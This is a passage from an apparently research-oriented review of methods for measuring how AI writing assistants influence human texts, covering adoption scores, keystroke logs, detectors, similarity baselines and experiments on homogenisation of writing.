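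These measures are also poorly suited to outlines. One of the outline's five points was "His reaction upon seeing Bob", and a writer could follow it without using any of those words except the name. The participants' own accounts suggest that the scores missed some of this influence. Similarity was higher for the direct answer, but of the 37 people who said they had used the suggestion, 22 had received the outline and 15 the direct answer, although almost equal numbers of participants had received each. More of the 37 said that the suggestion had given them direction (22) than that they had taken or paraphrased its wording (10).

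The baseline has to come from the same task as the text being tested. Unassisted answers to the analytical question had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.104 to a suggestion their writers had not seen. Scenes written with the outline averaged 0.087, so a single cutoff for both tasks would tend to flag people who had no help and miss people who did.

Even within one task, the scores are weak evidence about any individual writer. The direct answer had a large effect on Jaccard similarity by the usual standards (an effect size of 0.90). But if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen assisted text would score higher than a randomly chosen unassisted one only about 74% of the time.

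Welzel and Vincent also built an editor that uses bars to show writers how closely their draft matches the AI text they have consulted, and watched four students use it. One tried to lower the bars, while another decided they could rely on the AI more. Feedback like this may make people more aware of what they are taking, but it also lets them lower the score by rewording a borrowed idea.

### Tracing phrases back to the model

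A writer may ask a chatbot for several drafts and also give it text to improve. Similarity to its output then has two possible causes, because the chatbot may be repeating the writer's own words. Jo and Raghavan deal with this by tracing each n-gram in the final text:

1. Look for the n-gram in everything the model wrote during the session. If it isn't there, it doesn't count as the model's.
2. If it is there, find the earliest output that contains it and the model prompt that produced that output.
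3. If the n-gram is also in that model prompt, the user typed it first, so it doesn't count.
4. Otherwise, attribute it to the model.

The adoption score is

A = n-grams attributed to the model / all n-grams in the final text.

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot, "Help me say that my bus would be late." It answers, "Closing Market Street would bring more trade to local shops, but my bus would be late." The resident replies to the city, "Closing Market Street would bring noise, and my bus would be late."

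The reply has twelve words, so it has ten 3-grams. Six of them are in the chatbot's answer. Three of those six, "my bus would", "bus would be" and "would be late", are also in the resident's request, so they don't count. The other three, "Closing Market Street", "Market Street would" and "Street would bring", give an adoption score of 3/10, or 0.30. Without the exclusion, the score would be 0.60.

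In this example, the resident could easily have taken "Closing Market Street" from the city's question, but the method would not detect this because it checks only the model prompt that produced the matching output. It would also miss a phrase the writer had already typed in the essay but not in the chat.

Longer n-grams make such coincidences rarer. Jo and Raghavan used runs of ten words for short stories of 250 to 350 words. For product pitches of 100 to 125 words they used runs of three, which cover a similar share of the text. But small edits can break long runs. If a writer copied a whole story but changed every tenth word, no run of ten would survive and the score would be zero.

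To catch paraphrases, they also split the final text and the model's outputs into passages such as sentences. A passage counts as the model's if its embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 with that of a passage in the model's output, unless it also matches the user's request. In the story experiment, this score and the n-gram scores all correlated with one another at 0.94 or higher. Few participants can therefore have disguised copied text by changing occasional words, though writers who expect to be checked might do so. Neither the embedding score nor the n-gram scores are designed to detect a borrowed plot or argument that the writer develops in new sentences.

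### Counting accepted suggestions

Autocomplete creates a simpler record because the writer either accepts each suggestion or keeps typing. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* used these records from 149 people in India and the United States. Each person wrote two short texts on subjects such as a favourite food, while GPT-4o suggested continuations of up to ten words.

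Three of the four groups saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions. The researchers expected the chart to make people rely on the AI less and write more distinctively. They measured reliance as the AI's share of the characters in the final text, and the acceptance rate as the share of suggestions that people accepted.

| Group | AI's share of the text | Suggestions accepted | Average similarity between essays |
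|---|---|---|---|
| No chart | 36.4% | 8.7% | 0.531 |
| Chart only | 23.8% | 7.7% | 0.462 |
| Survey of own values, then chart | 29.7% | 6.5% | 0.581 |
| Chart comparing own values with the AI's | 32.2% | 6.5% | 0.596 |

Only the group that saw the chart without first answering the survey had a significantly lower AI share than the group without a chart. None of the differences in acceptance was significant.

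People accepted only 8.7% of the suggestions, but the AI supplied more than a third of the text. The software requested suggestions every half second, so people passed over many of them just by continuing to type. Someone who saw 46 suggestions and accepted four would have an acceptance rate of 8.7%. If those four supplied 22 words of a 60-word text, the AI's share would be 37%. Because the acceptance rate depends on how often the software makes suggestions, rates from different products are not comparable.

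The share of suggestions a writer accepts and the AI's share of the text can move in opposite directions. American participants who saw only the chart accepted about a quarter more of their suggestions than Americans who saw no chart, but the AI's share of their text was about half as large (11.3% compared with 21.9%).

The study defines the modification rate as the share of all suggestions that people accepted and then changed. On that definition it can't exceed the acceptance rate, but for the group without a chart the study reports a modification rate of 11.4% and an acceptance rate of 8.7%. The modification rate was probably calculated as a share of accepted suggestions instead. A suggestion also counted as modified if it no longer appeared in the final text, so correcting one word would count the same as deleting the whole phrase.

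The last column of the table also gives reason for caution, because the essays in two groups were more alike on average than those in the group without a chart, even though the AI supplied less of their text. The study's test of similarity used more observations than there were essays, which suggests that it treated pairs of essays as independent and overstated the precision of these averages.

### Recording the writing process

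Researchers can use a keystroke log to trace each character from its first appearance to the final text. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) analysed 1,447 sessions in which 63 people wrote stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model. The log recorded whether each insertion came from the writer or the model. Writers kept 92.8% of the characters they had accepted from the model and 90.4% of their own.

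This survival rate doesn't measure the model's share of the text. A person who accepts one sentence and keeps it has a survival rate of 100%, even if they wrote the other fifty themselves. Davalos and Zhang point out that survival may be high because people stopped checking suggestions, or because they carefully chose short ones. Writers typically paused for 2.8 seconds after accepting a suggestion, which was long enough to read it.

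Many logs record when text appeared but not where it came from. Davalos and Zhang tested whether timing alone could separate three kinds of session: those with fewer than three insertions from the model, those with more, and simulated sessions in which someone pasted 90% to 98% of the text and lightly edited it. Their classifier found almost all the simulated sessions and misidentified only one of the 1,447 real sessions as simulated. It was much worse at telling minimal use from ordinary collaboration. The near-perfect result depends on how the researchers designed the simulation, since they had no public records of people delegating a whole text. The classifier could miss someone who slowly retyped a chatbot's answer, and could wrongly flag someone who drafted an essay in another program and pasted it in.

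#### When the writer has a draft first

*NIRVANA* recorded 77 students' keystrokes and conversations with ChatGPT. Its human contribution ratio is the share of words in the final essay that the student typed. If HA and HD are the numbers of their own words that a student added and deleted, and GP and GD are the numbers of ChatGPT's words that the student pasted and deleted, then

contribution ratio = (HA − HD) / [(HA − HD) + (GP − GD)].

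Suppose a student writes 300 words, asks ChatGPT to polish them, and replaces the draft with its 320-word version. The contribution ratio is zero, the same as for a student who pasted an essay without writing anything. The dataset's second measure includes work that is no longer visible:

edit ratio = (HA + HD + GD) / (HA + HD + GP + GD).

The first student now scores 600/920, or 0.65, and the second scores zero. In practice, 11 of the 77 students had final essays that were mostly ChatGPT's text but had an average edit ratio of 0.64, often because they had written a draft first. Another 14 had averages close to zero on both measures.

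The edit ratio counts deletion as a human contribution, so a student who pastes a 320-word answer, deletes it and pastes another of the same length scores 0.33 without typing a word of the essay. Neither ratio measures where the ideas came from. One student took ideas from ChatGPT's answer to the task prompt and then wrote the essay independently. The dataset groups this student with those who did most of the writing themselves.

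#### Influence on words people typed themselves

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for that kind of influence in 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some worked alone, while others had an autocomplete assistant instructed to favour or criticise social media. For those with an assistant, accepted suggestions made up about 31% of their text on average.

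The researchers used a language model to label the suggestions and the writing with 20 topics, such as addiction or contact with friends. The odds that someone wrote about a topic were 3.97 times as high if they had seen a suggestion about it. When the analysis included only words people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.50 to 1.82), so measures of accepted text would miss some of the suggestions' influence.

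Some of the association could come from writers influencing the suggestions, because autocomplete continues what the writer has already started. A person who begins a sentence about addiction is likely to receive a suggestion about it. This explains less well why people with the critical assistant wrote more about harms such as addiction and loneliness, while people with the favourable one wrote more about benefits.

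Interviews with 19 other people show that suggestions can affect a text even when the writer doesn't copy them. One person said of their edited suggestions, "It's the same ideas, but just written differently." Another rejected a suggestion but wrote about the same topic from the opposite side. An acceptance log would record that as a rejection, even though the topic came from the assistant.

### Estimating AI editing from the finished text

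If nobody kept the suggestions or the keystrokes, a researcher might use an AI-text detector instead. Older detectors sort texts into human and machine writing, so they can't measure how much help a person had. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on pairs of human originals and their AI-edited versions, so that it learns which words changed and by how much. The trained detector needs only the finished text to estimate the extent of AI editing word by word.

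The overall score is S = Q × M, where Q is the share of words that the AI edited and M is the average size of those edits. Light changes to 60% of the words (M = 0.3) and heavy changes to 20% (M = 0.9) both give S = 0.18. In tests, a randomly chosen edited word received a higher score than a randomly chosen unedited one 88.5% of the time, and the overall score had a rank correlation of 0.861 with the actual amount of editing.

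These results are good enough for comparing groups of texts, but they don't establish what happened to a particular one. Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, describes writing an article with GPT-6.1 and checking it with Pangram, a commercial detector. The AI score rose from 10% to 23% after the human author rewrote the final version, then fell to 17% after typographical corrections. This is only one article, scored with a different detector, and Bao and colleagues found that human editing of AI text usually lowered their score. Still, a teacher who saw only the 23% would have no reason to guess that a person had just rewritten the text.

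A detector can't show which suggestion a writer saw or whether an idea came from it. Deletions are a particular problem because a detector can only score words that are still in the text. For the same reason, it can't score a point the writer never made, such as Chloe's complaint about noise.

### Why adoption is not yet overreliance

All these measures can show, with varying degrees of confidence, that the model contributed to a text. To find out whether it harmed the writer's aims, researchers need to measure something else, such as accuracy, learning or whether the text expresses what its author thinks. Welzel and Vincent could measure how much participants adopted, but they couldn't measure how often participants accepted false claims, because they had checked the suggestions for accuracy before the experiment.

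A fall in adoption is equally hard to judge. The chart of GPT-4o's values led one group to use less of the model's text, but most of the suggestions were neutral towards the values on the chart. Participants may have avoided unwanted influence, or rejected useful help because of a chart that had little to do with it.

Researchers already plant errors in tasks with a right answer, and doing so could help here too. The model's false claim about the buses would work as a planted error. If Ana deleted that sentence and kept everything else, the model's share of her text would barely change, but she would no longer tell the city something false about her own bus.

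## Shared tasks and other causes of similarity

Dev's reply resembled the model's answer because Dev had read the same points in the local paper. Most groups of writers share something like that newspaper, and a fair baseline has to allow for it.

### Why people write alike without a model

The task prompt is the most obvious cause of similarity. If the city asks whether it should close Market Street to cars at weekends, almost every reply will contain "street", "cars" and "weekends", and most will cover the same few subjects. If the city encloses a leaflet with traffic counts, many residents will repeat the counts. If it asks how they usually travel, every reply will say. A tight word limit leaves less room for distinctive personal details. Letters to a council also have conventions, such as stating a position and ending with a request. People who learned at school to write an introduction,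 three reasons and a conclusion may all organise their replies that way.

Subject and genre can change a similarity score considerably. Su and colleagues measured the average distance between 1,000 lines of text, each 201 to 300 characters long. The average was 0.812 for news alone, 0.917 for a mix of news and scientific abstracts, and 0.952 when they added material from GitHub and YouTube. The average rose because the sources were more varied, without any change in how people wrote.

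People's answers converge strongly when a task leaves little room for variation. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) examined people's completions of 846 analogies, such as "beggar is to poverty as child is to ___". It randomly split the human answers to each analogy in half and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.898 between the average embeddings of the two halves. The closest language model's answers had a cosine similarity of only 0.825 with the human ones. The 0.898 means that two random groups of people favoured much the same answers, but averages hide individual differences, so any two people may still have answered differently.

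### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

Researchers disagree about how much of the similarity between language models' answers comes from the shared task. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each.

Jiang and colleagues found that individual models often gave similar answers when given the same request more than once. For the 25 models in their main analysis, the average cosine similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with about 70% for the full set of models. Different models also gave similar answers, with average cosines mostly between 0.71 and 0.82. As a baseline, they paired answers at random from the whole collection, and these pairs had cosines between 0.1 and 0.2.

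Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. They reported that the 25 models' answers formed "just two primary clusters", one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. They warned that repeated exposure to such uniform answers could make human thought more uniform too.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined these claims. They collected new answers from 15 models and also analysed answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models.

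#### A more demanding baseline

The original baseline might compare two answers on unrelated topics, such as a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Answers to the same question will be more alike than these if the writers stay on topic, whether they are humans or machines.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same model prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified different ideas by grouping the answers' embeddings and, separately, by having a language model label the main idea in each answer. The last row of this table gives the original paper's figures for a sampling method intended to increase variety.

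| Pairs of answers | Median cosine | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different model prompts | about 0.11 | – | about 0.05% |
| Same model prompt, different ideas according to the labels | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same model prompt, different groups of embeddings | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same model prompt, same model, any ideas | – | 81% | 61.2% |

A cosine above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers express the same idea. Much of the apparent convergence comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, since the original pairs exceeded 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

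That remainder doesn't show that models are less varied than people. The new baseline leaves out every pair with the same idea, so any group in which some writers share an idea will tend to exceed it. The 61.2% comes from comparing each model with itself, while the different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models, so part of the gap may come from individual models' habits of style. The 61.2% also appears to count averages for each model prompt, which vary less than single pairs do.

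The new baseline could also hide some convergence. It consists of models' answers, so a style shared by all models would raise the baseline too. Schaeffer and colleagues found almost no effect of style across different topics. Answers to different model prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. Style may still matter when the topic is the same, but testing that would require human answers.

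Neither study has a usable set of human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that favours the metaphor may be reflecting human writing. Even identical answers need a human comparison, because many people would complete "as busy as a" with the same word. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three model prompts online, but suspected that language models had written most of them and did not use them as a baseline.

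Another of the original results has the same problem. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight different models on average. If every model wrote in a completely distinct way, all 50 would come from one model. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, they would come from about 22. Nobody knows what the number would be for 25 people who each wrote 50 answers.

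#### Clusters on a two-dimensional plot

The claim about two clusters came from a plot. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, so plotting them on a page means reducing them to two. A common method is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and the plot shows only the first two. Texts that differ in other directions can then appear at the same point. For example, the points (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 9) are far apart but coincide if the plot leaves out the third number.

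The first two directions accounted for only 25% to 41% of the variation in Schaeffer and colleagues' new answers, depending on the topic and embedding model, and for 18% to 19% in the original models' answers about time. Even the two-dimensional plot of the new answers about time showed roughly six groups. Three clustering methods that used many more dimensions found between 4 and 52 groups per topic. Deliberately coarse settings could still produce two, so the number of groups depends partly on the researcher's choices.

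A more direct test is to record what each answer compares time to, which Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model do for both sets. In the new set, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver. In the original models' answers, 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% mentioned weaving. Some answers contained several metaphors, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but the answers were still highly repetitive. Much of the variety in the new set came from models that offered several metaphors. Of the 617 answers that gave only one, 85.1% used the river. Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute this concentration. They also tested eleven other topics and found that time was among the least varied, so the example makes models look more repetitive than they usually are.

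The two groups also disagree about the remedy. Because the sampling method made little difference, Jiang and colleagues called for changes to how developers train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one method's failure is little reason to expect others to fail, particularly since there is no good evidence that this one increases variety at all. They instead tried five new wordings of the request, including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery. Among the answers that a model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the most effective wordings. The number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, and the study didn't test whether the answers were as good.

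Jiang and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. Their original paper acknowledges that embeddings may miss some kinds of creative variation, that the contrast between rivers and weavers may be too simple, and that some convergence is statistically expected, but these caveats don't make up for the missing human baseline.

#### Comparing a model with itself

Qiu and colleagues used a baseline that keeps the model prompt the same. They compared the distance between different models' answers with the distance between one model's own answers. They also removed instructions such as "write in bullet points" from the model prompts, because these would make every answer look alike. Their score is

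N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within),

where D_between is the average distance between different models' answers to the same model prompt, D_within is the average distance between one model's answers to it, and D_random is the average distance between answers drawn from all the models and model prompts. A score of 1 means that different models' answers are as close together as one model's own. A score of 0 means that they are no closer than random pairs.

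Across 18 models and 279 model prompts, N was 0.905 for embeddings but 0.341 for BLEU, which measures shared phrases, and 0.101 for how answers ended. The models made broadly similar points but differed in their wording and in how they ended their answers.

The score for embeddings still depends heavily on topic. D_random was 0.895, mainly because most random pairs were answers to different model prompts, whereas D_between was 0.176 and D_within was 0.101. The difference between D_between and D_within is small relative to D_random, so N is close to 1, even though answers from different models were 74% further apart than answers from the same model. Neither N nor the 74% difference measures how varied people's answers would be.

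### Identical and merely similar model prompts

Unrelated questions make too weak a baseline. Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, tried similar questions instead. The study examined 51,240 stories that five models wrote in response to the same 10,248 prompts. Payam used 213 story features from an existing dataset, such as who narrates the story and whether events happen in order.

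For each model prompt, Payam found the three others that were most similar in meaning. The Residual Convergence Index is

RCI = (D_matched − D_same) / D_matched,

where D_same is the average distance between two models' stories for the same model prompt, and D_matched is the average distance between one model's story and the other model's stories for the three similar model prompts. The index averaged 0.409 across seven groups of features, so stories from identical model prompts were about 41% closer together than stories from similar ones.

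This comparison does not isolate the models' own tendencies, because similar model prompts can still ask for different stories. In a check of 120 pairs, Payam judged only two to be nearly equivalent. The index also fell as the matches became closer. These results use only the single nearest match:

| Minimum cosine between the two model prompts | Model prompts remaining | Average RCI |
|---|---|---|
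| None | 10,248 | 0.397 |
| 0.65 | 6,048 | 0.389 |
| 0.70 | 2,223 | 0.352 |
| 0.75 | 690 | 0.250 |
| 0.80 | 383 | 0.174 |

Payam cautions that each step also changes which model prompts remain, and that it is unclear whether even closer matches would bring the index to zero.

If the matched model prompt were identical to the original, D_matched and D_same would be equal on average, and the index would be 0 however much the models resembled each other. The index would also be 0 for two models that wrote almost the same story whatever the request, with both distances at 0.10, even though they had converged almost completely. If two other models followed detailed instructions closely, D_same might be 0.30 and D_matched 0.50, which gives an index of 0.40. The index therefore mainly measures how much the stories depend on the model prompt. Two novelists working from the same brief would probably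 have a positive index too.

Payam describes the index only as a contrast with the chosen comparison, not as a tendency independent of the model prompt. The paper has no human comparison because the dataset's creators derived the model prompts from stories people had already written, so those people had never responded to the prompts.

The index also depends on who describes the stories. For 40 model prompts and 14 features, it was 0.380 with the dataset's descriptions and 0.187 with Payam's, which started from an AI's suggestions.

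### Ways to control for the task

To test whether a model makes people's writing more alike, researchers can give everyone the same task prompt and randomly choose who may use the model. The topic, reading and word limit affect both groups. If the average similarity is 0.70 without the model and 0.74 with it, access to the model raised similarity by about 0.04, apart from any difference due to chance.

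Random assignment doesn't stop people in the unaided group from using a chatbot. In the earlier example, pairs of texts by reliant writers had an average similarity of 0.80, and all other pairs averaged 0.70. If everyone in the group given access relied on the model and 60% of the unaided group secretly did too, the unaided group would score 0.736. The measured effect would fall from 0.10 to 0.064.

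A restrictive task can also hide reliance on a model. If a leaflet and a short word limit have already made the unaided replies nearly identical, even heavy use of a model can't make the texts much more alike. The difference between the groups with and without access to a model also includes every other effect of access, such as longer texts or less time spent on the reading.

#### Human answers as a baseline

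Studies of models' own answers need human answers to the same question. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle the respondents' data. The average cosine similarity was 0.347 between people's answers and 0.535 between models' answers. The Jaccard similarity was 0.099 for people and 0.125 for models.

The models' answers were also longer, with a median of 31 words compared with 12, and covered a median of four themes compared with one. That alone could make them more alike. Suppose people and models choose at random from ten themes. Two people who mention one theme each will share it 10% of the time, while two models that mention four each will share at least one 93% of the time. In the survey, however, people concentrated on fewer themes than the models did. For example, 29.6% of people wanted the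 operator to delete their data, compared with 11.1% of the models' answers.

Human answers are a fair baseline only if people were given the same instructions as the models. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that human-written stories were less alike than stories from ten language models. If the people had chosen their own subjects, part of such a gap would come from the difference in task.

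Similarity also depends on who the writers are, since a varied group has more to draw on. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people completed the phrase "It feels like" for four scenarios. A language model then did the same task as each person, using their age, native language, education and other details. The study compared metaphors only within the same scenario. This design matches the task and part of each writer's background, but a questionnaire leaves out most of what a person might draw on for a metaphor.

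People who write without a model are increasingly hard to find, as Schaeffer and colleagues' abandoned pilot suggests. Texts from before ChatGPT avoid that problem, but their writers had read different news and often had different reasons for writing.

#### Comparing different tasks

Researchers can't always arrange for everyone to do the same task. A teacher might compare this year's essays about one novel with last year's about another. This is risky because tasks that seem similar may allow very different amounts of variety, as Payam's check of 120 pairs shows. Setting the same question in both years removes this difference, but the teaching, the reading and the students may still have changed.

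#### Removing wording and controlling length

Researchers can delete the task prompt's phrases and any quotations from the reading before they compare texts. Everyone who completes the prompt "It feels like" uses those words, so they don't show whether the writers converged. If both groups used the phrase, it may have little effect on the difference between them. But the phrase makes up a larger share of a short text than of a long one, so it can still distort a comparison between groups whose answers differ in length.

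Deleting phrases that match the reading doesn't remove facts that writers took from it and put in their own words. If a chatbot quotes the city's leaflet and a resident copies the quotation from the chatbot, deleting it also removes evidence of the model's influence.

Payam tried a similar correction by leaving out the features that seemed most closely related to each model prompt. The index barely changed, from 0.409 to 0.406, but the correction removed only about two of the 213 features on average. It was also unreliable in borderline cases, where it matched Payam's own judgement 62.1% of the time. The small change is therefore weak evidence that the instructions had little influence.

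Researchers can control for length by comparing only texts of similar length. But if a model makes people write more, this method compares model users who wrote less than usual for their group with unaided writers who wrote more than usual for theirs. These writers may not be typical of their groups in other ways. Texts of equal length can also contain different numbers of points.

#### Using several task prompts

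A result from one question may not apply to others. With a thousand essays about Market Street, researchers can measure a model's effect on that topic precisely, but they can't tell whether it has the same effect on book reviews or lab reports. A single example can also be unusually favourable to a claim, as the metaphors about time were.

Researchers who use several task prompts should measure similarity within each one and then average the results. If they pool essays on ten equally common topics, only about one pair in ten shares a topic. A rise in similarity of 0.05 within every topic would appear as a rise of about 0.005 overall if pairs from different topics became no more alike. The average still depends on which task prompts the researchers chose. They would learn little from ten opinion questions about writing that has to report the same facts.

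## What controlled experiments found

Padmakumar and He's experiment meets several of these requirements, since it used ten task prompts and had people write with and without a model. Its 38 writers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, wrote 300 essays of about 300 words each on questions such as whether college athletes should be paid. In each session, a writer wrote three essays on different topics: one alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT. OpenAI made both models but had tuned only InstructGPT on human feedback. The researchers randomised the topics and the order.

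In the assisted sessions, pressing the Tab key brought up five possible continuations. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all.

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points between writers (ROUGE-L) | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Model's share of the text | – | 35.6% | 32.5% |
| Acceptance rate | – | 71.3% | 70.5% |
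| Similarity among the five suggestions (ROUGE-L) | – | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Writers adopted about as much text from one model as from the other, but only InstructGPT significantly increased between-writer similarity, by 0.0124, or about 8%, over writing alone. This may be because InstructGPT's five suggestions resembled one another more (last row), so two writers who accepted the same amount of its text were more likely to end up with similar essays.

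Some of the repeated wording came from the task prompts. The most common five-word phrases in the InstructGPT essays included "selfish to pursue risky sports" and "on animal welfare when humans", which the model had copied from the questions. This copying could also have raised the key-point scores, because ROUGE-L counts shared words.

Padmakumar and He concluded that the models' text caused the convergence and that the writers' own contributions stayed much the same. The evidence for the second conclusion is better for wording than for ideas. The phrases people typed themselves had about the same pattern of repetition whether or not a model helped them. For key points, however, the researchers compared only the two assisted groups, so they would have missed any influence that both models had on people's own ideas. Bhat and colleagues later found signs of such an influence in the words people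 typed themselves.

The results for individual topics are less certain. ROUGE-L similarity differed significantly between full essays written with InstructGPT and those written alone on seven of the ten topics. But the same tests also showed a significant difference between GPT-3 and writing alone on four topics, although GPT-3 had no significant effect overall. GPT-3's effect may have varied by topic, but ordinary t-tests also give too many false positives on scores of this kind.

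Two other early experiments had similar results. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that story ideas from GPT-4 made people's stories individually more creative but more similar to each other. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, reported that the ideas people developed with ChatGPT varied less from user to user. The models in all three experiments are now old, and later experiments have tested newer ones, other kinds of help and other groups of writers.

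### Writers in India and the United States

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, gave autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o to some writers, chosen at random. The 60 Indian and 58 American participants each wrote four short texts in English: an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave, and pieces about a favourite food, a public figure they admired and a favourite festival or holiday. Among participants who received suggestions, the model supplied 53% of the characters in the Indians' texts and 42% in the Americans'.

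Suggestions made texts more alike within each country, with an effect size of 0.26 for Indians and 0.33 for Americans. The effect was larger between countries, at 0.44. The average cosine similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them.

Cosine similarity can't show which group moved towards the other, so Agarwal and colleagues compared texts when only one country's writers had suggestions. Indians with suggestions wrote texts that were closer to those of unaided Americans than the texts of Indians without suggestions were (effect size 0.22). The corresponding effect for Americans with suggestions was 0.12. The researchers see this as a shift towards Western writing. But the Indian participants also took more of their text from the model, so their writing might have shifted more even if the suggestions had favoured neither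 culture.

The suggestions had a Western slant. The first food that the model suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Even so, people's choices changed little. Three of the 24 unaided Indians wrote about Christmas, compared with five of the 36 who had suggestions. Sushi was the favourite food in three of the assisted Indians' texts and in none of the unaided ones.

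Suggestions seem to have changed how people described their choices more than the choices themselves. Texts about Diwali written without suggestions often described worship and other rituals, while assisted ones tended to mention sweets, presents and family gatherings. Comparing only the subjects of the texts would miss this difference.

The p-values for these results are far too small because Agarwal and colleagues treated each pair of texts as an independent observation. In the comparison between countries, the 6,960 pairs came from only 118 people.

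In a separate test that supports the finding without using pairs, the researchers trained a program to recognise the writer's country from the text. On the leave-request emails, which gave little reason to mention food or festivals, it was correct 82.9% of the time for emails written without suggestions and 60% for those written with them. The assisted group had 36 Indians and 29 Americans, so always guessing "Indian" would have been correct 55% of the time. Each test used one email per person, so these percentages are imprecise, but the drop is large.

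### One assistant or two

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* tested chatbots that commented on people's drafts rather than putting words directly into the text, as autocomplete does. The comments were limited to 50 words at a time and offered suggestions rather than finished answers. Each of the 247 people in the analysis wrote an argumentative and a creative essay. One group worked alone, another had a single assistant (either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6), and a third had both, with different roles. For an argumentative essay, for example, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence.

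The researchers had a model extract three to five key points from each essay, then measured the average cosine similarity between key points from the same group and task prompt.

| Group | Similarity of key points |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.735 |
| One assistant | 0.748 |
| Two assistants | 0.737 |

The difference in similarity between one assistant and none had a p-value of 0.033 in a permutation test. With two assistants, similarity was almost the same as with none (p = 0.950). The paper concludes that the pair preserved more diversity than the single assistant, but the direct comparison between them gave p = 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Correcting for three comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.017, and the difference between one assistant and none would not be significant either.

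If the benefit of a second assistant is real, its cause is still unclear, because the pair differed from the single assistant both in using models from two companies and in having specialised roles. A single model told to play both roles might have worked just as well. Having different models across the group was apparently not enough, since some people with one assistant used GPT-5.2 and others used Claude, and their ideas still converged.

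Essay quality rose by 0.33 points on a five-point scale with one assistant and by 0.23 with two, but the difference between the two assisted groups was not significant. GPT-5.2, which was also one of the assistants, rated the essays. Its scores correlated fairly well with human raters' scores on a sample of essays.

The study also excluded about 41% of the 419 people it recruited because they failed an attention check or wrote too little. The researchers suspect that many of those excluded were automated respondents. Because the exclusions came after random assignment, the groups may have become less comparable if having an assistant affected who was excluded.

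### People who choose how much to use the model

Experimenters can randomly assign access to a model, but not reliance on it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. 45 had to write without a model, and 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. The researchers classed 28 of the 55 as light users because they had generated less than 40% of their text with the model. Twelve people with access chose not to use it for the essay.

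A language model then judged whether each essay answered yes, answered no or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without access. This is a relative increase, so a share of 20%, for example, would become about 34%. The paper gives the p-value as 0.017 in one place and below 0.036 in another.

Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the model's text did not convey people's actual opinions. Their main comparison doesn't establish this, because participants chose whether to use the model heavily. Suppose 30 of 100 people have no firm view on money and happiness. If 20 of those 30 leave most of the writing to the model, along with 30 of the other 70, then 40% of heavy users will have no firm view, compared with 30% of the whole group. Heavy users' essays could therefore be neutral more often even if the model changed nobody's position. To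 measure the effect of access, the researchers would have to compare all 55 participants who had it with all 45 who did not.

The heavy users' reports give some support to the researchers' interpretation. They rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without access rated theirs, although they were about as satisfied. On a two-dimensional plot of the essays' embeddings, heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster, while light users' essays were spread among the unaided ones. This difference could come from the amount of help or from existing differences between the people who chose to use more or less of it. Such a plot can also make groups look more compact than they are.

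A second analysis in the same paper avoids self-selection by removing the user's choice. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students had written essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their work. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the comments to three models. The students' own revisions made small changes in varied directions, while the models made larger changes in a common direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and the corrected version said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

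This comparison comes close to the definition of homogenisation because it includes the same writers' revisions of the same essays without a model. But as in Inoshita and colleagues' rewriting study, the students could not reject the models' changes.

#### Limiting access

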